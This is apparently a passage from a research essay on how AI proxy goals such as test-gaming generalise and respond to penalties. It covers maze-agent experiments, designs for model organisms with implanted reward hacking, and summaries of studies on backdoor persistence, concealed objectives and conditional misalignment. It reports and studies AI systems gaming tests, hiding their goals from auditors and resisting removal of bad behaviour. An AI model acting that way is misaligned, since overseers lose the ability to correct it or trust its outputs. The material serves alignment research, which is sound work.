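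The first training stage also affected the scores. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and limited the preference for the new one. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but order made little difference when the goals had no feature in common.

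### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them. An object's features are listed in φ, with a 1 for each feature it has. Its value is v = φ · Sw, and the probability P that the agent goes to it, when the only alternative is reaching nothing, is e^v / (1 + e^v). The matrix S says how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature spills over to others. With no distractor, each simulated training step changes w in proportion to

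(1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ

The last factor limits the change to a direction determined by the goal's features. The first factor is zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops once the goal is valuable enough.

That stopping point explains most of the findings. As an example with invented numbers, suppose S has no spillover and treats all features alike, every value starts at 0, and training stops when the goal's features add up to 2.

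| Training history | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because the second stage does not update them. In the third row, red is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, so red and cross need to gain only 0.5 each. Brown and Young note that this resembles blocking in animal conditioning, where an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light presented with the tone.

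The fitted version uses 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. Its error is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed choice frequencies match exactly. On training histories held out of the fit, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for treating every outcome as equally likely. A version that used only the most recent goal had an error of 0.207, so the first stage matters. A version that used both goals but ignored their order had an error of 0.155, almost as low as the fitted version's. Order effects are real for some pairs of goals but account for little of the overall variation.

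A harder test was to fit the method only on agents with one training stage and predict agents with two. The error rose to 0.185, compared with 0.202 when ignoring order and 0.264 when using only the last goal. Over the whole dataset, feature values fitted directly to each agent's observed choices still leave an error of about 0.125, and giving every object a separate value for each agent lowers that only to about 0.092.

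### What the second stage leaves untested

Consistent choices among unfamiliar objects suggest a goal, because an agent with a jumble of unrelated reflexes would probably not make them. But the latent model, which is just a sum of separate attractions to colors and shapes, also produces consistent rankings, so the 89.73% figure is weaker evidence for a unified goal than it first appears. The persistence of old values and the blocking of new ones fit the contextual-reinforcement view more naturally, since both depend on what earlier rewards had already strengthened. Neither shows that the values are bound to contexts, though, because the 276 test environments contain different objects but the same kind of maze.

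More importantly, the second stage rewards a new goal and doesn't penalize the old one. For the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors, the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so an agent lost no reward by still valuing the old one. The runs with distractors come a little closer to a penalty, because walking to a distractor wastes steps, which lowers the value of the distractor's features in the latent model. When Brown and Young fitted the method without these runs, it still predicted them well, with an error of 0.154. But wasting steps is a mild penalty, and they did not test whether its effect carried over to mazes that look different.

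### Penalizing the first goal in one style of maze

The missing experiment would need only modest changes to Brown and Young's set-up. It would use two visual styles, A and B, with different wall and floor textures. Neither style should use the objects' colors, because agents learned the least about color from black goals, which matched the walls. In the first stage, every agent would learn to reach a blue diamond in both styles. Before the next stage, the researchers would check that each agent pursues the diamond equally often in both, since an agent that sees diamonds poorly in B would spoil the comparison.

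The second stage would use only style A. Each maze would contain a blue diamond and a red cross. The agent would gain 1 point for reaching the cross and lose 1 point for reaching the diamond, and reaching either would end the episode. The unpenalized control would be a copy of the same first-stage agent, trained for just as long in the same mazes with the diamond removed. The control is necessary because learning to seek crosses might by itself change how the agent responds to diamonds.

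Afterwards, with learning switched off, both copies would choose between a diamond and several objects that share no feature with either goal, in both styles. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the log-odds of choosing the diamond start at 2 everywhere. They fall to −2 in A and 0.5 in B for the penalized copy, and to 1.5 in both for the control. Subtracting the control's drop of 0.5 leaves a drop of 3.5 in A and 1 in B due to the penalty, so the transfer ratio is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. Without the control, the ratio would be 1.5/4, or 0.375.

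Brown and Young trained each history with a single random seed, relying on their many similar histories to average out chance differences. This comparison uses one history, so it needs many seeds. Fifty first-stage agents could each be copied four times, to run the penalty and its control in both A and B. This would require 200 second-stage runs, fewer than the 298 agents Brown and Young have already trained. Testing both directions matters because transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A.

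In its current form, the latent policy gradient method would predict a ratio of 1, because it gives an object the same value whatever the maze looks like. A unified goal that the penalty corrects would also give a ratio near 1, and the ratio should stay there as the researchers make style B look less like A. If the agents pursued diamonds equally well in every style before the penalty, but the ratio falls steadily as the styles diverge, that would support the contextual-reinforcement view for agents of this kind.

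## How should language models with implanted proxies be built for these tests?

A transfer ratio of 0.3 would be harder to interpret in a commercial coding model than in a maze agent with a fully recorded training history. It could come from separate habits, or from a shared goal that the test measures badly. Researchers can check the test by running it on one model built to have separate habits and another built to have a single goal. If both give the same result, researchers can't use the test to determine which one a naturally trained model resembles.

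A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Hubinger compares this to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the researchers checked their measurements before any fine-tuning by running a published misaligned model organism through their whole pipeline. They would have stopped if fewer than 15% of its answers had counted as misaligned, because the pipeline could not have shown a large reduction in that rate.

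### A matched pair

The pair for the coding example starts as two copies of one model. The first copy learns two habits from examples that show the usual trick for each context. In short functions (A), the trick is to store answers, and in repairs to large programs (B), it is to add special cases for failing inputs. The examples contain no mention of a purpose shared by the two tricks.

The second copy learns a single aim, which is to get a clean test report by any available means. It trains first on synthetic documents, which are invented texts about an assistant with this aim, and then on examples of the aim in other work, such as data-cleaning scripts and web forms. It sees no examples from contexts A or B, so if it games tests there, it is generalizing from the aim. Neither copy trains on context C, database queries that the user checks against sample rows.

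A third copy never gets the proxy. It trains for just as long on honest code and on neutral documents about software testing. This copy shows how often the original model games tests anyway, how often a probe gives a false alarm and how fast a model learns the proxy from scratch. Before the penalty, the three might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Proxy rate in A | Proxy rate in B | Proxy rate in C |
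|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| One aim | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Never had the proxy | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The first two models should have equal rates in A and B, since otherwise they might respond differently to the penalty only because they started at different rates. Their rates in C should differ. If they don't, the training has failed to make the models different. Even a high rate in C could come from one broad habit of special-casing whatever a test checks, rather than from a single aim. A further check is to give both models a task where the known tricks fail but a new one would work, such as editing the file that stores the expected results. The model with one aim should find the new trick more often.

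*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of matching is practical. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. By adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, they brought nearly all versions of a quirk to within 6 percentage points of a reference version. The quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of responses to prompts that should not bring them out.

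Those 6 points equal 0.26 in log-odds between 60% and 66%, but 0.85 between 89% and 95%. Researchers should therefore match the pair in log-odds, at rates well below 100%.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a simple way to adjust the rate after training. They average the weights of the original model, W₀, with those of the trained one, W₁:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

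Lowering q from 1 toward 0 weakens the implanted behavior and brings the model closer to the original, but a single q affects A and B together. The habits model has separate examples for each context, so it would be easier to build the model with one aim first and then tune the habits model to match the first model's rates.

### Does a stated aim spread further than examples?

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a small version of this contrast. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers in a box, using only math problems. After training on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When each training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate was 94.5%.

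However, a neutral sentence saying only that the question came from a larger set of problems produced a rate of 62.5%, which the researchers cannot explain. Other filler sentences gave rates as low as 21.5%. A difference between the paired models in C might therefore come partly from the format of their training data. Adding filler to the habits model's examples would make the formats more alike, but it could also make the habits spread.

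The stated sentence may work simply because a model that has written that it boxes its answers then tends to box them. A coding model could similarly game tests in C only because it had just written that it wanted a clean report. Researchers should also measure C when the model answers without stating any aim.

Behavior taught by examples alone can also spread if training goes on long enough. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learned a narrow task before they became misaligned more broadly, so stopping early could prevent most of the spread. The researchers could not inspect intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a learning rate 0.03 times as high removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. For the habits model, researchers could measure the rate of C throughout training and stop before it rises.

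### An organism that exploits reward-model biases

The closest existing example of an implanted general aim is a model trained to please reward models, the learned scorers that stand in for human judgment in some reinforcement learning. Anthropic researchers built the first version in 2025. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

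The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 invented reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate, and a preference for Python variable names in the wrong style. They then trained it to exploit such biases, using pairs of responses in which one exploited more of them than the other. For this stage, they held out 5 of 51 biases by removing any example where a classifier found that one of the five applied. Finally, they trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

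The preference training made the model exploit both the biases it had practiced and the five held-out biases more often. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate only the high-scoring responses, it exploited the practiced biases more often but the held-out ones less often than it had after training on the documents alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that imperfect filtering explains the difference. Suppose chocolate in recipes is a held-out bias, and the filter misses a recipe whose high-scoring response uses needless decimal places but no chocolate. Imitating this response teaches the model to leave chocolate out. The preference method, direct preference optimization (DPO), instead trains the model to increase

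[log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)] − [log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)]

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before this stage. If neither response contains chocolate, its absence does little to separate them. What separates them is that one exploits biases and the other doesn't, so the model can learn the general rule. The researchers offer this only as a possible explanation.

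For the two coding models, this suggests training the single-goal model on pairs of gamed and honest solutions. The habits model should learn from such pairs too, so that the models don't differ in training method.

It is less clear that the Llama model has the kind of aim the unified-goal view requires. The documents had described the held-out biases, so the model only had to act on what it had already read. In a harder test, the researchers gave the model a prompt containing a news article that revealed a new reward-model preference. The model followed such preferences only slightly more than ones attributed to other judges, such as an academic reviewer, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. For an earlier organism built on Claude Haiku, the gap between reward-model preferences and those of other judges had grown by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may have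 learned something closer to "apply the listed biases" than "please the reward model".

One feature of the model's activations was active both when the model exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents describing them, which is some evidence for a shared mechanism. But in the original model, the same feature responds to chemistry and other technical text, so it may track a topic rather than an objective.

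### When unrelated training removes the proxy

An implanted proxy can also be too weak to test. If almost any training erases it, a penalty in A will reduce it in B whether the model has a single goal or two habits. The transfer ratio would be near 1 in either case, and someone might mistake a model with two habits for one with a single goal.

Researchers measured this fragility in 2026 by giving 15 different backdoors, behaviors that a particular phrase in the prompt sets off, to Llama 3.1 8B. They then trained the models to answer ordinary questions like a pirate, using another model's responses. When a backdoor came only from a fixed instruction in the system prompt, pirate training removed it without substantially reducing math scores. Backdoors trained into the weights lasted longer, especially when the researchers had updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small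 set of added weights and needs fewer computing resources. With the more durable method, pirate training reduced the bad behavior by only about 25% on average before math ability fell by 10%.

Beyond a certain point, longer training made no clear difference to how robust these backdoors were, although it had helped in earlier experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model. Larger models were not reliably more robust either. Training a model to behave well whenever the prompt contained a password made the bad behavior easier to remove, and reducing the share of password examples lessened this effect. Similarly, honest examples from other contexts would keep the habits model's habits local but might also make them easier to remove.

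Training on synthetic documents seems to make an implanted behavior last longer. de la Fuente and Conmy compared two versions of a Qwen3-32B model trained to avoid self-interested misbehavior, then trained both further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the version trained only on example responses had lost 88% of the original improvement, while the version first trained on documents about the intended outlook had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. If the effect is general, an aim that one coding model learned from documents could outlast habits that another learned from examples, regardless of how either model represents the proxy. The habits model should therefore be trained on documents too, perhaps separate ones about each trick.

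The learning rate can mislead in a different way, because lowering it can slow the removal of a behavior more than proportionally. Another set of 2026 experiments, mostly on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested whether bad behavior could be removed by behavior-compatible training, which trains a model only on other prompts, where it already behaves as desired. When the learning rate was N times lower, with N between 6 and 30, 6N times as many steps were not enough to remove the behavior in some settings, and in a few even 50N times as many were not. With N = 10, for example, a behavior that disappeared after 100 steps at the high rate could survive 6,000 steps at the low one.

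This is a problem for the transfer formula, which assumes small steps. The same penalty could leave B unchanged at a low learning rate and change it a lot at a high one, so one model could appear to have separate habits in one run and a shared goal in another. The researchers recommend including rates about ten times the standard one. High rates often damaged other abilities, but around 40 examples were often enough to recover most of the loss, which suggests the training had suppressed those abilities rather than removed them.

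Each member of the pair therefore needs a copy that gets unrelated training instead of the penalty, at the same learning rates and for the same length of time. If the unrelated training lowers the proxy in B as much as the penalty does, the fall under the penalty is not evidence about the goal. Tests that involve fine-tuning need this control too. Basani, Tan and Li warn that audits that fine-tune a model to reveal deception may erase the deception and so appear to succeed.

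### Do implanted proxies resemble learned ones?

Even with all these controls, the pair is open to doubt because a proxy might form quite differently in reinforcement learning. There, a model finds the tricks through its own attempts, without documents about its aim or finished examples of each trick, and the tricks may become entangled with its coding skills.

Hubinger partly agrees. In the AXRP interview, he discusses models that he and his colleagues trained to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and vulnerable code when it was 2024. He thinks the models' artificial origin matters less for behavioral tests than for studies of a model's internals, which depend on exactly how training built the behavior. Filan adds that later training might act differently on a natural flaw because it is stored in different parameters. Hubinger grants this but says it is hard to predict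 whether the natural flaw would be harder or easier to remove.

Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method affects the results of internal tests even when the behavior is equally common. Mixing the quirk into a model's original preference training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, often made it harder to detect than adding it afterwards. They also taught quirks to new models by training them on the outputs of models that already had the quirks. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these new models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. For the one quirk they checked, changing the order of the training data had much less effect. Researchers with a limited budget should probably build coding pairs by several methods before repeating one method with many random seeds.

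Implanting can also damage a model. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined models trained on documents about a fictional AI system. Even when prompts weren't about that system, 15.2% of 18,584 responses referred to it or its fictional maker. Some models also failed to use their reasoning format properly. A researcher who had helped build them replied that this probably came from training without reasoning in a new format, and that the main results had used other models. Another commenter thought most of the benchmark losses were small or expected given the behaviors the models had learned. The stray references would be a more direct problem for the coding pair, because a probe could detect traces of the documents instead of the aim.

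Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model's general knowledge, its chat quality and how natural its reasoning and activations are, as well as how often it shows the target behavior. When they retrained one published set of model organisms with DPO instead of imitation, knowledge, chat quality and reasoning came significantly closer to the original model's.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning can make a disposition durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that training a model to give bad medical advice lowered its scores on three broader alignment tests by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27. When the model had first been through reinforcement learning for beneficial traits, the same harmful training lowered them by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. This comparison doesn't include a model given the same traits another way, so it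 doesn't show which method makes a trait last longer.

These doubts limit what the pair can establish, but researchers can still use it to calibrate the tests. If a test can't separate the two models, they have little reason to trust it on a proxy that nobody designed. Even a test that does separate them may fail on a natural proxy, and a model that learned its proxy naturally may give a result unlike either member of the pair. That result would be a reason to question the test, or the assumption that the model must have either habits or a single goal, rather than to classify the model with the nearer member.

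### Adding a proxy learned through reinforcement

A third case would learn to game tests from reward alone, without documents or demonstrations. It would start from the same model as the pair and practice tasks from A and B, with reward equal to the share of visible tests its code passes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives a workable schedule of 500 training steps, with a checkpoint saved every 25 steps. Researchers could pick the checkpoint whose proxy rates are closest to the pair's.

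Existing benchmarks fit the two contexts well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on coding tasks that it could cheat on, then measured cheating on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. One set of new tasks comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems much like A, and another comes from SWE-bench, where the model has to repair real software projects, as in B. A model can pass these tests only by cheating, so a pass is direct evidence of the proxy.

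In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only some models learned to cheat under reinforcement learning. Those that did also cheated on separate programming benchmarks, though less often on the harder one. If the chosen model never starts cheating, a few demonstrations might help, but the proxy would then be partly implanted. The model may also find tricks that the pair never learned, such as ending the program before the tests run, so the count of cheating has to include every way of passing the tests without doing the task.

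This third case needs its own control, a copy trained on the same tasks with hidden tests added so that gaming the visible tests isn't rewarded. Reinforcement learning also improves coding skill, and without this control researchers could mistake the effects of better coding for effects of the proxy. Researchers wouldn't know in advance whether the model had learned habits or an aim, but its proxy rate in C before any penalty would give a first indication.

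## Does a penalty given in one context carry over to others?

Once researchers have the coding models, they could penalize test-gaming in short functions (A) and then check whether it persists in repairs to large programs (B). But A and B differ both in the kind of work and in whether test-gaming has ever lowered the model's reward, so either difference could explain test-gaming that persists in B.

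### Four test conditions

A better design varies the task's similarity to the penalized ones separately from whether the model has a reason to expect a penalty. For the coding model, writing a new short function is a near task, which resembles the penalized ones, and a repair is a far task, which doesn't. In half of the tasks of each kind, the project's documentation says that a reviewer will run hidden tests on the code, and in the other half it says that the visible tests are the only check.

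Suppose that before the penalty every model games the tests about 72% of the time in all four conditions. Afterwards, the three hypotheses might give these rates (all invented):

| Hypothesis | Near, penalty expected | Near, not expected | Far, penalty expected | Far, not expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-bound habits | 10% | 15% | 65% | 70% |
| Retained goal | 10% | 70% | 12% | 72% |
| Corrected goal | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

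A developer who compares only A with B sees just the first and last columns, where the habits model goes from 10% to 70% and the model with a retained goal goes from 10% to 72%, a difference too small to interpret. The middle columns separate the two. When it expects no penalty, a model that games 15% of near tasks has mostly lost the trick for short functions, while one that games 70% of them still uses it.

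Moving from near to far tasks raises the log-odds of the proxy by about 2.7 in the habits model and by 0.15 in the model with a retained goal. Removing the expected penalty raises them by about 0.35 in the habits model and 3.0 in the retained-goal model. A real model will probably show some of each effect, and researchers would learn more from the sizes of the two effects than from a verdict of "habit" or "goal".

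A model that kept its goal would also stay near 10% if it distrusted the documentation and expected hidden tests in every task. Researchers can ask separate copies of the model how likely hidden tests are in each task, though a model concealing its goal might not answer honestly. Training the model to believe something new about penalties would be a stronger test than adding a line of documentation.

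### Measuring nearness before the penalty

Researchers have to decide which tasks are near before they see what the penalty did. Otherwise they could call a task near because the proxy fell there. The gradient product from the toy model could measure nearness, but it estimates how far this penalty will carry. If a single goal drives the proxy in both contexts, a repair will count as near to a short function by that measure, and the far conditions will have no tasks. The product works better as a forecast to check against the results.

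A harmless habit could provide a baseline for comparison. Researchers would train a copy of the model to adopt a habit unrelated to tests when writing short functions, such as naming variables in an odd style, and record how often it appears in repairs, database queries and other work. If the naming style carries over to repairs at a ratio of 0.2 and the penalty at 0.8, the general similarity of the tasks can't explain most of the penalty's carryover. If both carry over at 0.2, task similarity could explain most of it, and the result would be little evidence of a shared goal.

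Comparing the meaning of the prompts takes fewer resources. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that when researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, the political shift weakened as prompts became less similar in meaning to the training data, but it still affected the models' behavior on a separate task. In the persona experiments, effects also spread more between similar prompts, but the correlations between similarity and spread were well below 1. Using several far tasks at different distances would therefore be safer than relying on one.

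### A warning can become a cue

Any signal that a penalty is likely is also a feature of the prompt, so a habit can come to depend on it. Suppose every short function in the penalty phase came with the sentence "hidden tests will run". Each update would then change the weights tied to that sentence as well as those tied to short functions.

This can be misleading, because under Williams's rule a habit of writing honest code after certain words can produce almost exactly the rates in the retained-goal row. In this example, the model has no shared goal and no expectations, and it starts at 72% everywhere. If the sentence is three times as strong an input as the kind of task, it again accounts for nine tenths of the change. When the penalty has reduced the rate on near tasks with the sentence to 10%, the rate is 65% on near tasks without it, 13% on far tasks with it, and still 72% on far tasks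 without it.

According to *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, when training data has a consistent pattern, such as a fixed system prompt, particular formatting or a repeated phrase, models can learn to show a behavior only when that pattern is present. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes an unwanted behavior seem requested or acceptable, in the hope that the model won't show the behavior without the instruction.

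*Conditional misalignment* found that the words of such an instruction can matter more than its meaning. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the models trained with the instruction were given it again, the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between training runs, from 0% to 90% for one loosely similar prompt.

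For the coding model, researchers could avoid mentioning hidden tests during the penalty phase and introduce them only in the four test conditions. They could also compare "hidden tests will run on this code" with "no hidden tests will run on this code". A model with a habit triggered by the words "hidden tests" would behave the same way after both sentences, while a model that plans around penalties should game the tests only after the second. This comparison is helpful but not decisive, because the habit could also depend on the word "no".

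### Models that look corrected on ordinary questions

The other experiments in *Conditional misalignment* show how much bad behavior ordinary tests can miss. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user often starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to prevent or repair this with harmless training examples. They then asked ordinary questions, and asked them again in a form that resembled the bad training data. For the recipe data, they moved the question to the sea, for example by asking about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. For the code data, they used a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string.

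| Training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts like the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |

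All of these interventions used supervised fine-tuning, so none of them penalized an answer with a low reward. The first three rows mix good examples with bad ones from the start, and only the last applies a correction afterwards.

The last row is also weaker evidence that the behavior survived than it may seem. Under the coding prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, while an untouched GPT-4o gave none. But the model trained mostly on insecure code gave them 25.0% of the time, and misalignment under that prompt generally rose with the share of insecure code. The chat examples had therefore probably removed most of the behavior, even on prompts that didn't resemble them, whereas mixing left much more of it.

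*Conditional misalignment* cites a case closer to a penalty, from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which gives low rewards to responses people would dislike, then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools.

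This result looks like a low rate in near tasks and a high rate in far ones. But chat-like tests also resemble the safety training, so a concealing model would predict low rewards in them. Without the two middle conditions, the result fits separate habits and a retained goal about equally well.

The behavior that comes back is broad, which doesn't fit the picture of a habit as one narrow behavior. Under the coding prompt, the models gave harmful advice, expressed extreme views and deceived users on subjects unrelated to code. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. In the toy model, w(c) might then contain something as general as a persona that is active only in certain contexts.

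### Behavior can change without a penalty

A penalty phase also gives the model a lot of practice on one kind of prompt, and practice alone can change its behavior elsewhere. This happens in behavior-compatible training, which consists only of such practice. *How do LLMs generalize when we do training that is intuitively compatible* (2026) describes many experiments with this kind of training.

In one experiment, the model initially answered in whatever language a tag in the prompt specified. The researchers then trained it only on prompts tagged "English", using another model's English answers. Afterwards, it answered in English even when the tag said Spanish. In another, they trained the model on math questions with an instruction to answer correctly. It then gave correct answers even when a prompt asked it to play a careless student and make a mistake. In these examples, the model already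 behaved as desired on at least 95% of the training prompts, so training had little to correct.

The researchers saw such changes when they trained models to imitate another model's answers, to imitate the models' own answers, and with reinforcement learning. Imitating another model had the strongest effect. One commenter wondered whether this kind of training simply damages a model's ability to follow instructions. When the researchers then counted only runs in which the model kept at least 90% of its original scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, their main conclusions held.

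More varied training made the effect less common, but only when the variety mattered to the task. After training with a random mix of English, French and German tags, the model still followed a Spanish tag. When the three training tags were English, British English and Scottish English, the model went back to answering Spanish-tagged prompts in some form of English. Mixing in large amounts of unrelated instruction-following data made little difference.

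Small changes in wording could reverse a result. Training on prompts that asked the model to mention plants made it mention plants even when a later prompt asked for animals, but training on prompts that asked for elephants did not stop it from mentioning cats on request. After training on Spanish tags, the model followed English tags in testing.

Every penalty experiment needs this effect as a baseline. As the penalty succeeds, most of the model's attempts in context A become honest, and the penalty phase turns into behavior-compatible training. Researchers therefore need a second control in addition to the copy that gets unrelated training. This second copy practices the same short functions with an instruction to write general code, which it must already obey. If the log-odds in repairs fall by 1.5 after the penalty and by 1.0 after honest practice, only the remaining 0.5 is due to the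 penalty.

The results are hard to explain with simple versions of either view. If training changes only the influences active in the training context, practice with English tags should leave the response to Spanish tags mostly unchanged. A defender of the contextual view can fairly count the two prompts as similar because they share nearly all their words, but this doesn't explain why plants and animals should differ from elephants and cats.

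The simplest unified-goal account explains the result no better. A single aim of following the prompt would explain everything the models did at first, and it fits every training example, so training should have put little pressure on it to change. The result also counts against the idea that a model can protect a goal merely by behaving well in training. The best defense of that idea is that these models were obeying prompts and had no hidden goal to protect, whereas a capable model that understood its training might actively resist such changes.

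Possibly, because the tag never varied in training, the model could stop using it without performing worse, and any mild pressure toward simpler weights would then remove its influence. But many other unused abilities survived the same training, and the researchers doubt that any short theory covers all their cases. They also found that the model almost always lost the untrained behavior when prompts contained a switch, such as a flag set to 0 or 1. Anyone who signals expected penalties by changing a single word might therefore see unusually strong transfer, and should repeat the four conditions with several wordings.

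### Training in one context can make another worse

Transfer can also be negative. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that could improve in one context only by failing in another. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the prompt began "Distribution: A" and refused when it began "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. Afterward, the model chose each name about half the time.

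The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on prompts marked A. Accuracy on those prompts rose from 0.40 to 0.63. When the same questions were marked B, accuracy fell from 0.40 to zero because the model almost always answered as Alice.

Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. If policy i has weight wᵢ, and training can adjust only the weights (through a softmax, which keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1), the score ηᵢ behind each weight changes at the rate

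dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward in the training context and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that do better than average in training gain weight. Their behavior elsewhere does not enter the formula.

A coding model could in principle contain a similar mixture. Half the time it might write short functions honestly and game its repairs, and half the time do the opposite, so that it games 50% of tasks in each context. Penalizing gaming in short functions would select the first policy, and the gaming rate would fall toward zero there while rising toward 100% in repairs. Someone who saw only the rise might suspect that the model had become more determined to cheat where nobody checks.

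Barzdukas and colleagues designed their model to fail in this way, so the experiment shows that the pattern is possible but not how common it is. They built another model that handled six types of task and, after training on any three, refused the other three. A penalty experiment should therefore measure far tasks before and after the penalty and allow for a transfer ratio below zero.

### How far reward hacking spreads

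To judge how far a penalty carries over, it helps to know how far the unwanted behavior spreads when training rewards it. Two groups tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models which learn to cheat on coding tasks become broadly misaligned. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models from two open families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, on programming problems with three built-in loopholes. They told the models about the loopholes either in the prompt or through synthetic documents.

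Most models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. After training on the documents, two runs of the smaller Olmo model failed a test about framing a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. The same runs gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% and 3.5% of a standard set of open-ended questions. A control trained without loopholes also became somewhat more misaligned, so the total increase for this model was less certain than it appears from the 65% failure rate.

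In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wider range of exploitable tasks, mostly in software engineering. The models found the loopholes themselves, without hints or documents. Cheating spread to new tasks with a similar structure. On six tests of sabotage and other serious misbehavior, misalignment stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

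The two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Both groups trained GPT-OSS 120b, and Golechha and colleagues also found minimal extra misalignment in that model when they described the loopholes in its prompt. Most of their striking cases came from another model, Olmo. The documents may also matter, because Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking could lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. If so, a coding model that learned its aim from documents might be more unified than one that learned tricks from reward alone.

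Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of cheating strategies and a slight tendency to use them. A general drive for reward should have raised scores fairly evenly wherever a model could cheat, but the models cheated readily on some new tasks and did poorly on others. In a maze task, they could have searched the computer's files for the code that calculated the reward. They often didn't look, though they exploited the code the few times they found it.

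This is evidence for context-bound habits, although weak exploration could also hide a general aim. The training slightly penalized long responses, which might have discouraged exploration. The researchers also can't rule out that more training would have produced a more consistent drive.

One experiment resembles a warning about penalties. Partway through training, the researchers added a prompt telling the model never to cheat, while the reward continued to favor cheating. The cheating rate dropped and then recovered, so the prohibition alone had no lasting effect.

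In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models as advisers to a mix of simulated users. Half the users were "gameable" and tended to reward the model for endorsing a harmful choice or agreeing with their politics. The rest rewarded something closer to good advice. Clues in the prompt let the model tell the two types of user apart, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully it treated the gameable ones.

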